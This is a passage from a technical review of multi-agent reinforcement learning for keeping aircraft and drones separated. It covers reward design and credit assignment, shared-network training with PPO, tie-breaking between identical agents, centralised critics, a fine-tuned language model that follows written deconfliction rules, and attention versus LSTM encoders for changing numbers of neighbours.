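| Still flying after 18 minutes | −1, and the drone leaves the simulation | Discourages waiting indefinitely |

With these numbers, giving way reduces a drone's reward only slightly. A drone that hovers for a minute at a safe distance loses about 0.02 points, while one that spends a minute 300 metres from another drone loses one point.

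The time limit is harder to defend, because running out of time is penalised as heavily as a near mid-air collision. Suppose a blocked drone is certain to miss the limit if it waits, but has an even chance of getting through if it pushes ahead. Leaving out the small terms, waiting scores −1 and pushing ahead scores −0.45 on average, so the riskier choice scores better. The drones cannot deliberately exploit this, because their observations do not include the time. Trained drones also rarely reached the limit, as their flights took less than nine minutes on average. But the same formula could cause problems in heavier traffic or if the network were given the time.

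One way to avoid such trade-offs is to separate safety from the main reward. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and the main reward contains no collision penalty. The training program treats collisions as a separate constraint with an adjustable weight, which it lowers when the agents do better than a set safety threshold and raises when they do worse. The designer then has to choose an acceptable level of safety, but doesn't have to decide how many minutes of delay a collision is worth.

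A designer can also write the order of arrival into the reward. In *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility* (2024), an air taxi receives a reward for heading to the landing site when its turn comes and a penalty for entering the landing zone out of turn. It also loses 10 points for coming within 100 metres of another vehicle, a penalty that shrinks to almost nothing by 500 metres. This settles who goes first only because something outside the reward has already assigned the turns.

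### One score for the whole team

None of these terms fixes the problem of the third aircraft. The simplest remedy is to add up the rewards of all the aircraft and give each one the total. A would then lose points when F and C breached the minimum, and would have a reason to speed up again.

Badea, Groot and colleagues, in *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, chose a team reward to penalise aircraft that contribute to a loss of separation without being part of it. Their simulated aircraft can turn as well as change speed, and each breach of the 5-mile minimum takes 10 points off the total.

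They also acknowledge the main drawback, known as the credit assignment problem. When the total falls, an aircraft's software cannot determine whether its own action was responsible. Suppose A's choice determines whether F and C lose a point each, while every other aircraft has an independent 10% chance of losing a point for unrelated reasons. With 10 other aircraft, these unrelated losses give the total a standard deviation of about 1 point across episodes. With 100, the standard deviation is 3 points, so A's 2-point effect is much harder to detect. The number of episodes needed to detect it grows in proportion to the number of other aircraft.

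With 10 aircraft in the airspace sharing a team reward, Badea and colleagues recorded an average of about one loss of separation every two episodes, so a team reward can work at that scale. They did not train the same system with local rewards, so it is unclear whether the team reward helped.

### Paying for the difference an aircraft makes

A difference reward keeps the team's goal but removes most of the noise. In 2008, Tumer and Agogino, in *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, wrote it as

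*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* − *z*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ)

where *G* is the score of the whole system and *z* is everything that happened. The second term is the score the system would have had if a fixed substitute, *c*ᵢ, had replaced agent *i*'s part in events, *z*ᵢ. The substitute can simply be the agent's absence, and then *D*ᵢ measures how much better or worse the system did because the agent was there.

In the example with A, F and C, let *G* start at 0 and drop by 1 for each aircraft that loses separation. If A stays slow, F and C lose separation and *G* is −2. Without A, F would never have slowed down, no aircraft would have lost separation, and *G* would have been 0. A's difference reward is therefore −2 − 0 = −2. If A speeds up again, its difference reward is 0 − 0 = 0, so A gains 2 points by speeding up.

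If two unrelated aircraft lose separation elsewhere in the sector while A is still slow, *G* falls to −4 and the score without A falls to −2. A's reward is still −2, because the unrelated breach lowers both scores equally. A's choices don't affect the score without A, so anything A does to raise its own reward raises the team's score by the same amount.

Tumer and Agogino tested the idea on traffic flow, which involves planning from 20 minutes to eight hours ahead. Each of their 40 agents was a fixed point on the map that controlled the aircraft due to pass through it. In separate experiments, the agents set the spacing between aircraft, held aircraft on the ground or rerouted them. With 300 simulated aircraft, agents that learned from difference rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with agents that all received the system's score.

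The system-wide score did particularly badly when the agents controlled ground delays. If every agent chooses the same delay, the congestion happens later, much as A and B still collide if both slow down by the same amount. The right choice depends heavily on what the others do, and a noisy score causes the most trouble in such cases. But these results concern congestion and delay, so they don't show that difference rewards would keep individual aircraft apart.

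The second term also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out what would have happened without each agent. Tumer and Agogino tested an estimate that needed one simulator run per time step instead of one per agent, and it clearly outperformed the system-wide score. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer trained a model to predict the system's score so that they could calculate difference rewards quickly.

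Singh, Kumar and Lau, in *Learning and Exploiting Shaped Reward Models for Large Scale Multiagent RL*, applied a similar method to aircraft that control only their speed. They divided the airspace into zones and trained a network to predict the reward from how many aircraft were in each zone and what they were doing. They then used the network to estimate how much the total reward would change if one more aircraft took a particular action in a particular zone.

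Their version compares the score with and without A, the third aircraft, only at a single moment, leaving the other aircraft where they are. By the time F and C lose separation, removing A changes nothing, so A's difference reward for that step is zero. The 2-point incentive in the example appears only if the whole episode is rerun without A, which is the heavy computation that the shortcut avoids.

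### Comparing individual and team rewards

Few experiments compare these rewards for keeping aircraft apart. The closest comparison is by Singh and colleagues, who used the same kind of simulation and the same penalties as Brittain and Wei. With 20 aircraft, nearly all the methods they tested performed about equally well. With 50 or 100 aircraft arriving in quick succession, their difference rewards led to lower total penalties than Brittain and Wei's method with local rewards. They also trained on 20 days of recorded traffic around Heathrow and tested on another 10, and again their method did best. They show the results only as bar charts, so the size of the advantage can only be estimated. The two methods differ in more than the reward, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole advantage.

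They also tried a single team reward, but left it out of the charts because the aircraft did not improve during training. This is the most direct evidence against a team reward for speed control, although it rests on one sentence about one set-up. Badea and colleagues' aircraft did learn from a team reward, but there were only 10 of them and they had more ways to manoeuvre.

Studies of drones on other tasks mostly favour giving each agent some individual credit. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), individual rewards beat a shared reward at all five task densities. *Multi-UAV Adaptive Path Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that drones planned better together when training estimated each one's contribution than when it used the team's performance alone. But the choice doesn't always matter. *Investigation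 of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found that switching to a team reward made little difference to several learning methods in the video game Space Invaders.

Two papers on simulated air combat favour different rewards. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that individual rewards worked best and a shared reward worst. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) uses a team reward, chosen after informal tests because aircraft with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left their formation exposed. Those individual rewards were based on measures such as an aircraft's own angle to an opponent, which did not depend on whether a teammate was in trouble. A local separation reward gives aircraft less reason to act selfishly,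 because both lose points whenever they get too close to each other.

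## Training one network for every aircraft

Whatever the reward, an aircraft's score depends on what the others do, and during training the others are still learning too. Brittain and Wei dealt with this in 2019 by training a single neural network and giving every aircraft a copy, which they said "encourages cooperation". Sharing a network makes all the aircraft respond to the same situation in the same way, but whether training rewards an aircraft for helping the others depends on how the training program assigns credit.

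### The sector as a Markov game

Researchers usually describe this kind of problem as a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at once, their joint action changes the state, and each receives its own reward. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a version in which each agent observes only part of the state. In Brittain and Wei's sectors, the game has the following parts.

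| Part of the game | In the sector |
|---|---|
| Agents | The aircraft |
| State | The route, position, speed and acceleration of every aircraft |
| Joint action | One speed choice from each aircraft |
| Transition | The simulator moves all the aircraft forward 12 seconds |
| Rewards | One number per aircraft, based on its distance from its nearest neighbour |
| Observations | An aircraft's own data and those of three neighbours |

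"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. Each aircraft tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of its own rewards averaged over possible episodes, but those rewards depend on every aircraft's policy. The best policy for one aircraft therefore depends on the policies of the others, just as the right speed for A depended on B.

Partial observation makes the game harder. An aircraft that observes three neighbours cannot anticipate that a fourth aircraft is about to make one of them slow down. Two traffic situations that require different speeds can also produce the same observation, and the network then has to treat them alike.

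### Why aircraft that learn separately often fail

The simplest approach is to give each aircraft its own network, which treats the other aircraft as part of the environment, like the wind. This is called independent learning, and Ming Tan studied it in 1993. Brittain and Wei write that it often fails because each agent keeps changing its policy, which changes what the others should do. They cite Tan and a 2012 survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat.

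Suppose A and B again choose only between slowing down and speeding up, and early in training both happen to speed up 55% of the time. Slowing down is the safer choice for each of them. If both networks shift to slowing down 90% of the time, the aircraft make the same choice in 82% of encounters, up from about 50%. Each network has adapted correctly to the other's earlier behaviour, but the result is worse for both. The next round of training will push both back towards speeding up.

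Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that independent learners lose the mathematical guarantee that training will converge and cannot always distinguish chance events from another agent's experiments. If A slows down and still loses separation, its software can't tell whether slowing down was a mistake or B was trying something unusual.

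A network trained only on one aircraft's flights would also have very little experience to learn from, because an aircraft crosses a sector in minutes. Tan found that sharing policies or experience between agents generally helped, but sharing extra observations could hinder learning, partly because it gave each agent more situations to learn about.

### How the shared network learns

Brittain and Wei use centralised training with decentralised execution. The training program learns from the combined experience of all the aircraft, but in flight each aircraft acts on its own observations.

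At the start of an episode, every aircraft receives a copy of the network's current weights, which stay fixed until the episode ends. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft feeds its observation into its copy of the network. One part of the network, the actor, outputs a probability for each of the three speed choices, and the aircraft samples its action from these probabilities. Another part, the critic, estimates the total reward the aircraft will collect from that point on. The actor and critic share most of their layers, which leaves fewer weights to train.

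The training program records each observation, action and reward, and whether the aircraft has finished its flight. It then pools the records from all the aircraft, updates the network's weights and sends the new weights to every aircraft. Brittain and Wei send weights only between episodes because sending a new network to an aircraft mid-route could take a lot of resources.

One episode of random traffic is a poor test of a policy, so it helps to collect several before each update. Brittain and colleagues write that their earlier systems ran five episodes one after another for each update. In 2020 they ran 30 in parallel, which cut the time for 100,000 episodes from 5–8 days to 3–5 hours.

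The update begins with the advantage, *A*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. If the critic predicted a return of −2.0 and the aircraft got −1.4, the advantage is +0.6. The program can calculate the actual return from one or more steps of real rewards plus the critic's estimate of the rest. The 2020 system averages the results for all these step counts, giving each longer calculation 5% less weight than the one before.

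A simple update would make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but a large step can ruin a policy that was working. Brittain and Wei therefore use the loss function from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Let ρ be the probability of the recorded action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO looks for weights that maximise

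E[min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)]

where E is the average over the recorded decisions, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Brittain and Wei set ε to 0.2. If the old network slowed down with a probability of 0.30 and that worked well, raising the probability to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If it worked badly, the objective stops improving once the probability has fallen to 0.24. Taking the smaller of the two terms limits only the gains. If an update has made a bad action more likely, the full penalty still applies.

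Clipping is useful when all the aircraft are learning at once. In the example with A and B, it would raise each aircraft's probability of slowing down from 45% to about 54% in one update, instead of to 90%, so they would still make the same choice only about half the time. The limit isn't strict, because the same weights determine the network's output for every observation. The objective also includes a small bonus for keeping the choices random, so that the network doesn't settle on one choice too early.

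Experiments in another setting support clipping. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained teams of units to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II, and removing clipping led to poor results on all six maps they examined. Training with smaller steps instead did not make up for it.

### The 2019 experiment

Brittain and Wei tested their method in the BlueSky simulator on two sectors, one where three routes formed two crossings and another where two routes merged into one. In each episode, 30 Boeing 747-400s entered at random intervals of four to six minutes. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft chose between its minimum cruise speed, current speed and maximum cruise speed.

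Each aircraft observed its three nearest relevant neighbours. A neighbour was relevant if it was on the same route, or if it was on a conflicting route and had not yet reached the crossing. Leaving out irrelevant aircraft was critical for training to converge.

Training ran for 20,000 episodes on the crossings, which took less than four days, and for 5,000 on the merge. The network was doing well after about 7,500 episodes on the crossings and 2,000 on the merge. Merging is usually the harder task, but it may have been quicker to learn here because that sector had only one meeting point.

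They then fixed the weights and ran 200 test episodes in each sector. The score was the number of aircraft that left without a loss of separation, defined as coming closer than 3 nautical miles to another aircraft.

| Sector | Mean score out of 30 | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes, two crossings | 29.99 | 0.141 | 30 |
| Two routes, one merge | 30 | Not given | 30 |

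In the crossings, it seems that only one pair of aircraft lost separation in 6,000 flights. If one episode scored 28 and the other 199 scored 30, the mean would be 29.99 and the standard deviation 0.141, as reported. Two episodes scoring 29 would give the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. Brittain and Wei express the result as 99.97% of conflicts resolved, although the score counts aircraft rather than conflicts. They suggest that some arrangements of traffic may make it impossible to maintain 3 miles, and that the system would then alert a human controller.

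This is a strong result for a first attempt, but the study did not compare the shared network with any other method. In 2020, Brittain and colleagues had aircraft choose speeds at random in three similar sectors, and average scores were between 10 and 18 out of 30. Against that baseline, the 2019 network had clearly learned something useful, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of its success came from sharing the network, from the reward or from PPO.

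### Does sharing a network encourage cooperation?

Brittain and Wei argue that one network can be trained to improve the joint expected return of all the aircraft, and that this encourages cooperation. Brittain and colleagues repeated the argument in 2020. One can check this argument by comparing their update with the update that would increase the total reward.

For simplicity, leave out clipping, discounting and the critic, and consider one decision by each of two aircraft, A and B. Let *g*ᴬ be the change in the network's weights that would make A's chosen action more likely, and *G*ᴬ the sum of A's rewards from then on. Define *g*ᴮ and *G*ᴮ in the same way for B. When the program credits each action with its own aircraft's reward, the average update is

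*g*ᴬ*G*ᴬ + *g*ᴮ*G*ᴮ

The gradient of the total reward, which is the direction in which the total rises fastest, is

*g*ᴬ(*G*ᴬ + *G*ᴮ) + *g*ᴮ(*G*ᴬ + *G*ᴮ)

The first expression omits *g*ᴬ*G*ᴮ, which credits A's action with its effect on B, and *g*ᴮ*G*ᴬ, which credits B's action with its effect on A. With *n* aircraft, the full gradient has *n* terms per decision, while the own-reward update has one.

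*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives the own-reward update for any number of agents with a shared policy, and *Breaking the mold* (2024) derives the total-reward gradient for two agents. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) point out that learning from local rewards completely ignores the extra terms in the total-reward gradient, which they call cross-agent gradients.

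Even when aircraft share a network, updating it on each aircraft's own reward ignores how that aircraft's actions affect the others. Suppose two aircraft use the same network, and each can make a speed change that lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 3. If the network makes this change with probability *p*, each aircraft's average score is 3*p* − *p* = 2*p*, so both do best when *p* is 1. But the 3 points an aircraft receives depend only on the other's action. Its own speed change only lowers its reward, so the own-reward update drives *p* down to 0. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and both aircraft end up with an average score of 0 instead of 2, even though one network controls them both.

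The 2019 reward avoids this problem when only two aircraft are involved. It depends on the distance between them, so A and B receive the same reward at every step while both are in the sector. *G*ᴬ then equals *G*ᴮ, and the full gradient is exactly twice the own-reward update, so including the missing terms would not change the update's direction.

The missing terms can matter when a third aircraft is involved. In the earlier example, A could prevent a loss of separation between F and C by speeding up again, but its own reward would hardly change. The points that F and C would save appear only in the terms that the update leaves out. F's penalty still changes the shared network, but it changes what the network does in F's position and does not teach an aircraft in A's position that its own speed caused the loss of separation.

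So the claim holds for isolated pairs, but because of the reward rather than the shared network. Sharing the network provides data from thirty aircraft for each update, including both sides of every encounter, and it lets a newly arrived aircraft immediately follow the same conventions as the rest.

Training on the total reward would restore the missing terms, but also the noise that makes a team reward hard to learn from. Le and Ta propose a compromise: credit an agent with another's rewards only from the first moment its action could have affected the other. If A slows down, F might have to respond at its next decision, and C only after F has slowed. A's action would then receive credit or blame for what later happens to F and C, but not for an unrelated breach across the sector. Le and Ta prove that leaving out the earlier rewards doesn't change the average gradient. It reduces the number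 of samples needed when agents affect one another slowly or rarely, but not when every agent affects all the others at once. The method did well on several standard multi-agent tests, though none involved air traffic. It looks well suited to a sector with fixed routes, where it is fairly easy to work out which aircraft can affect which.

### When two copies make the same choice

A shared network can also fail when two aircraft are in identical situations. Suppose A and B are the same distance from the crossing, fly at the same speed, and have identical observations. If the network always outputs the same action for the same observation, both aircraft slow down or both speed up, and they collide. More training can't fix this, because any change to the network changes both aircraft's actions in the same way.

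*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) traces this problem to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous machines in a network cannot always break symmetry using deterministic rules. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) calculate how much agents can lose by sharing a policy. In their example, an even number of agents, *n*, each choose 0 or 1. They score 1 if one fixed half chooses 0 and the other half chooses 1, and nothing otherwise.

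With two agents, this is the same as the choice between slowing down and speeding up. If the shared policy speeds up with probability *p*, the aircraft make different choices with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This peaks at a half when *p* is a half, so the best shared policy is a coin toss. With *n* agents, separate policies could score 1 every time, but the best possible average score for a shared policy is 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/8 for four agents and about 1/500 for ten.

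Kuba and colleagues deliberately gave their agents nothing to distinguish them and only one chance to choose. A real sector is less restrictive, so it offers several ways around this problem. One is to give aircraft labels. Brittain and Wei's aircraft observe which route they are on, so the network can learn that traffic on one route goes first. Terry and colleagues prove that if every agent has its own label, a single network can represent any set of individual policies by using the label to select the matching one. A good shared policy therefore exists, though training still has to find it. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents failed to coordinate after the researchers removed their labels.

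Route labels are coarser than individual labels, but two aircraft on the same route are rarely tied, because one is ahead of the other.

Unequal distances also help. Aircraft enter at random times and seldom reach a crossing at exactly the same moment, so the network can learn to send the nearer one first. Brittain and Wei similarly note that identical networks can choose different actions because the aircraft are in different states. The rule becomes unreliable when the distances are almost equal, because a network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so the two aircraft tend to get almost equal probabilities. Errors in the reported positions could even make both aircraft appear to be the nearer one.

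Random choice can break the remaining ties. If the network outputs probabilities and each aircraft draws its action from them, A may slow down while B speeds up even when their observations match. If they make the same choice, they can try again 12 seconds later. In the 40-mile example, all six tries fail in about one of 64 encounters, provided that the aircraft keep to their choices once they differ.

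Once two aircraft have chosen different speeds, their situations are no longer identical, so the network can learn to keep to the choice. After 12 seconds at 480 and 420 knots, one aircraft is 0.2 miles closer to the crossing and 60 knots faster, and both can observe this. From then on, the rule "the aircraft in front goes first" is enough. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest something similar for StarCraft, where a hard simultaneous choice may turn into a series of easier ones. However, a network that sometimes picks the less likely speed to break ties may also do so when there is no tie.

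Aircraft could also choose in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* notes that this always breaks the tie, but someone has to impose an order, and the number of rounds grows with the number of agents. Aircraft would need another priority rule, like the address ranking in TCAS, and each would have to send a message before the next could decide.

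### Critics that observe every aircraft

In much of the multi-agent literature, centralised training means that agents pool their experience and a critic observes all of them during training. Aircraft don't need the critic to choose their speeds, so it can be discarded before they fly. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) credits the methods MADDPG and COMA with making such critics popular. Razzaghi and colleagues list two uses of MADDPG in air traffic, one to resolve conflicts between pairs of aircraft and one intended to reduce the workload of controllers and pilots.

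MADDPG and COMA would treat the third aircraft differently. As *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, so agents can have different rewards, while COMA uses one critic for all of them. With MADDPG and local rewards, A's critic could observe F and C but would predict only A's reward, so A would have no new incentive to speed up. COMA's critic predicts the team's reward, which includes what happens to F and C. COMA compares A's action with the average of A's alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed, much like a difference reward.

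Whose reward the critic predicts therefore matters more than how much information it receives. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for agents that share a team reward, a critic with every agent's history of observations and actions gives the same average policy update as separate critics that each have one agent's history. A central critic thus can't fix a failure to cooperate that occurs with separate ones.

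A central critic also makes the updates noisier. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a local critic's estimates average over what the other agents might do, while a central critic's estimates change with each action they take. The paper's proofs assume that the critics have finished learning. In practice a central critic may be easier to train, and Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on most of their test tasks.

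The StarCraft experiments mostly favoured local critics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used almost the same arrangement as Brittain and Wei, with PPO, shared weights and a critic that sees only its own agent's observations. On three difficult maps, their agents had median win rates of 80%, 60% and 90%. A rival group's published results with a central critic were 0%, 9% and 80%. These results are good evidence that a local critic can be enough, but they reveal little about local rewards, because all the agents received the team's reward.

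Kuba and colleagues give each agent its own network instead of a shared one. In their first example, two agents each pick a number and both receive the product. If the numbers average −0.25 and 0.25, the first agent does better by raising its number and the second by lowering its own. Either change helps if made alone, but if both agents move by 1, the average product falls from −0.06 to −0.56. Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents one after another, and each update takes into account the ones already made. In theory, performance then never gets worse from one round to the next, and a practical version beat several PPO-based methods in StarCraft and on simulated robots. Maintaining a separate network for every aircraft that might enter a sector would be awkward, but one for each route might be manageable.

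### Teaching a language model written rules

In the training methods described so far, aircraft discover their own conventions. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) instead wrote the conventions down and trained a language model to follow them. All three work at George Washington University, and Wei also co-wrote the 2019 study.

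They started with if-then rules that determine whether a drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up, based on its current speed, its distance to the next waypoint and the two closest drones ahead. The rules distinguish traffic on the same route from traffic on crossing or merging routes, and include a tie-breaker. The team ran the rules in BlueSky with 20 to 30 drones over Frisco, Texas, and collected more than 38,000 examples in under ten minutes. They then turned each example into a written description of the traffic, paired with the action the rules produced.

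Sharifi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-Math-7B, a small model by current standards, in two ways, both times training only a small set of added weights. The first was supervised training, in which the model learned to reproduce the correct answer. The second was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model produced four answers to each description and a clipped update like PPO's made the better-than-average ones more likely.

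They tested all three versions on new examples, then in simulated traffic where the model controlled ten drones and the rest followed the rules. The figures for simulated traffic are averages over ten episodes in each of three scenarios, A, B and C.

| | Original model | Supervised training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the rules | 27% | 88% | 53% |
| Near mid-air collisions per episode (A, B, C) | 3.5, 3.4, 4.0 | 1.0, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.7, 3.0, 2.3 |
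| Model-controlled drones that finish without one (A, B, C) | 12%, 20%, 5% | 77%, 62%, 52% | 57%, 27%, 42% |

Supervised training helped a lot, but the results are still far from safe. Even in the easiest scenario, almost a quarter of the model's drones failed to finish without a near mid-air collision. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model copied the rules imperfectly, since about one in eight of its answers differed from them. The rules themselves may also fail in heavy traffic. Sharifi and colleagues leave a proper comparison with rule-based and reinforcement-learning systems to future work, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

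GRPO did slightly better than supervised training in one respect, producing 0.6 near mid-air collisions per episode between two model-controlled drones in scenario C, compared with 0.8. Sharifi and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO can improve coordination, but the difference is small for ten episodes in which the count varied by about 0.5 either way. The reward also gave GRPO little opportunity to teach coordination, because it depended on whether an answer matched the rules' action and how closely its wording matched the reference answer, not on whether the drones stayed apart.

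The original model is also slow. It needs about 0.2 seconds per drone to answer, so a single computer would take six seconds to serve 30 drones. Running a copy on each drone would avoid the queue, but every drone would have to carry hardware able to run a model with seven billion weights. By comparison, the 2019 network has layers of at most 256 units.

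## How each aircraft takes account of a changing number of neighbours

The network that Brittain and Wei trained in 2019 takes data on exactly three neighbours. The first layer of a plain neural network multiplies each input by its own weights, so the designer has to fix the number of inputs before training. If each aircraft contributes five numbers, an ownship and three neighbours fill 20 inputs, and the network has no weights for a fourth neighbour's data.

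The number of aircraft that matter to the ownship changes as traffic enters the sector, passes a crossing or leaves. An aircraft can't give way to a neighbour missing from its observation, so the choice of which neighbours to leave out limits how well the aircraft can cooperate.

### Keeping only the nearest

The simplest solution is to pick a number N and have each aircraft observe only its N closest neighbours. If there are fewer than N, the program fills the empty places with dummy values.

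An aircraft that observes only its three nearest neighbours can miss one that it is on course to pass too closely. In the earlier four-aircraft example, A slows to let B cross first, F is 5 miles behind A, and C is 10 miles behind B on the other route. If each queue gains a follower, with G 5 miles behind F and H 5 miles behind C, then F's three nearest neighbours are A and G, both 5 miles away, and B, 60 miles away. C is 67 miles away, so F does not observe it. C's three nearest are H, B and A, so C does not observe F either. If F slows to 420 knots along with A, it is on course to pass 1.2 miles from C.

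Under Brittain and Wei's rule for relevant neighbours, B drops off F's list after five minutes, when B reaches the crossing, and C takes its place. By then F is 10 miles from the crossing and C is 12.5. Even if F immediately sped up to 480 knots and C slowed to 420, they would pass 2.8 miles apart, less than the 3-mile minimum. A list with four places instead of three would have prevented this, but the same problem would occur with one more aircraft in each queue.

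Adding many more places gives the network more to learn, because each place has separate weights. The network has to learn separately how to respond to an intruder when it is the nearest aircraft, the second nearest and so on. When two intruders swap ranks, their data also swap places, although the traffic has hardly changed.

Distance is also a questionable measure of a neighbour's importance. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Comparing attention-based methods with long short-term memory for state encoding*, give parallel and head-on traffic as difficult cases. An aircraft flying alongside may stay close without becoming a threat, while one coming head-on is a threat when it is still far away. They acknowledge that many studies have had good results with a fixed selection.

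### Feeding in one aircraft at a time

Brittain and Wei next used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a type of network made for sequences such as sentences. It processes the intruders one by one and updates a fixed-size memory after each. After the last intruder, the rest of the network receives a summary of the same length whether there were two intruders or twenty.

For each number in the memory, the update is

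*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ

where *c*ₜ₋₁ is the old value and *g*ₜ is the new information from intruder *t*. The "forget gate" *f*ₜ and the "input gate" *i*ₜ lie between 0 and 1, and the network calculates both from the current intruder's data and its previous output. If the forget gate were 0.8 at every step, only 13% of what the first of ten intruders added would be left at the end. Training can push the gate closer to 1, but the network has to learn to do this.

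Aircraft in a sector have no meaningful order, unlike words in a sentence, so the designer has to choose one. Different orders produce different summaries of the same traffic. Putting the nearest aircraft last helps preserve its data, but it reintroduces the assumption that the nearest aircraft matters most. Groot and colleagues suggest sorting by the time until closest approach or by the severity of the predicted conflict, and leave both for later work.

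### Weighting every intruder

An attention layer processes all the intruders together and calculates how much each should count. It multiplies the ownship's data by a table of learned weights to produce a list of numbers called the query, *q*. It uses two other tables to turn each intruder's data into a key, *k*ᵢ, and a value, *v*ᵢ. The most common version, scaled dot-product attention, then has three steps.

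Score: *e*ᵢ = (*q* · *k*ᵢ) / √*d*

Weight: *α*ᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ)

Weighted sum: *h* = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The dot product *q* · *k*ᵢ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length of each list is *d*. The exponentials make all the weights positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The result, *h*, has the same length for any number of intruders, and their order doesn't affect it because *h* is a sum.

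Suppose the ownship is 40 miles from a crossing and three intruders are approaching on a perpendicular route, all at 450 knots. The scores below are invented, but a trained layer might produce similar ones. They come from dot products of 0, 6 and 2 with *d* equal to 4.

| Intruder | Miles from the crossing | Miles from the ownship | Closest approach if nobody acts | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
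| 1 | 5 | 40 | 25 miles | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 40 | 57 | 0 (collision) | 3 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 50 | 64 | 7 miles | 1 | 0.11 |

Intruder 1 is the nearest, but it matters least because it will clear the crossing in 40 seconds. An ownship that observed only its nearest neighbour would have no data on the aircraft it is about to hit. Brittain and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they switched to attention.

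If each value were just the intruder's distance from the crossing, the weighted sum would be 39.7 miles, close to the dangerous aircraft's distance of 40 miles. A plain average would be 31.7 miles.

The weighted sum loses information. Two intruders with equal weights, 30 and 50 miles from the crossing, would also give 40 miles, although neither is there. Real layers make such confusion less likely because each value contains several numbers and the layers usually run several sets of weights, called heads, in parallel. The weights are also only relative. A lone intruder gets a weight of 1 however harmless it is, so its value has to indicate how dangerous it is. Two intruders with identical data produce the same result as one.

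### The 2020 experiment

Brittain and colleagues called their attention system D2MAV-A. They compared it with a version that used an LSTM, a version that used the N closest aircraft, and aircraft that chose speeds at random. They ran the tests in three sector layouts for 200 episodes each and scored them out of 30, using the same measure as in 2019.

They report that attention improved performance, but the maximum score is 30, and their N-closest network had already scored 29.99 and 30 in the 2019 sectors. The larger difference was in the length of training. In the first layout, the attention version converged after 3,994 episodes and the LSTM version after 80,398, about twenty times as many. At the 2020 system's pace, 3,994 episodes take roughly ten minutes.

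In a test of how well training in one setting carried over to another, the attention network converged after 908 episodes, against 37,172 in the comparison run. A network that can adapt this quickly would be useful in practice because every sector has its own arrangement of routes.

The same trained network could also run with anywhere from 10 to 100 aircraft without retraining, which shows that it accepts data from however many aircraft there are. This is weaker evidence that it works in crowded airspace, because aircraft enter a sector one after another. An episode with 100 aircraft may last longer than one with 30 without being more crowded.

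The trained aircraft also changed speed less often than aircraft using the earlier systems. Attention may have helped by letting the network ignore intruders that didn't require a response. But the 2020 reward added a penalty for speed changes, which is a more obvious explanation.

The training times are also harder to interpret because the 2020 system based each update on 30 episodes, while the earlier ones used five. Larger batches make each update less noisy, but they also mean fewer updates for the same number of episodes, so it is not obvious that they would make a network converge after fewer episodes. The twentyfold gap is large enough that attention probably explains some of it. To find out how much, someone would have to train all the versions with the same reward and batch size.

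Attention has remained popular since then. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden applied it to low-altitude traffic in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, and Aziz and Wei used a transformer, a type of network built around attention layers.

### Is attention better than an LSTM?

The evidence conflicts for aircraft that keep to fixed routes and change only their speed. Groot and colleagues note that Deniz and colleagues (2024), who also studied this kind of traffic, found that the LSTM did better than attention.

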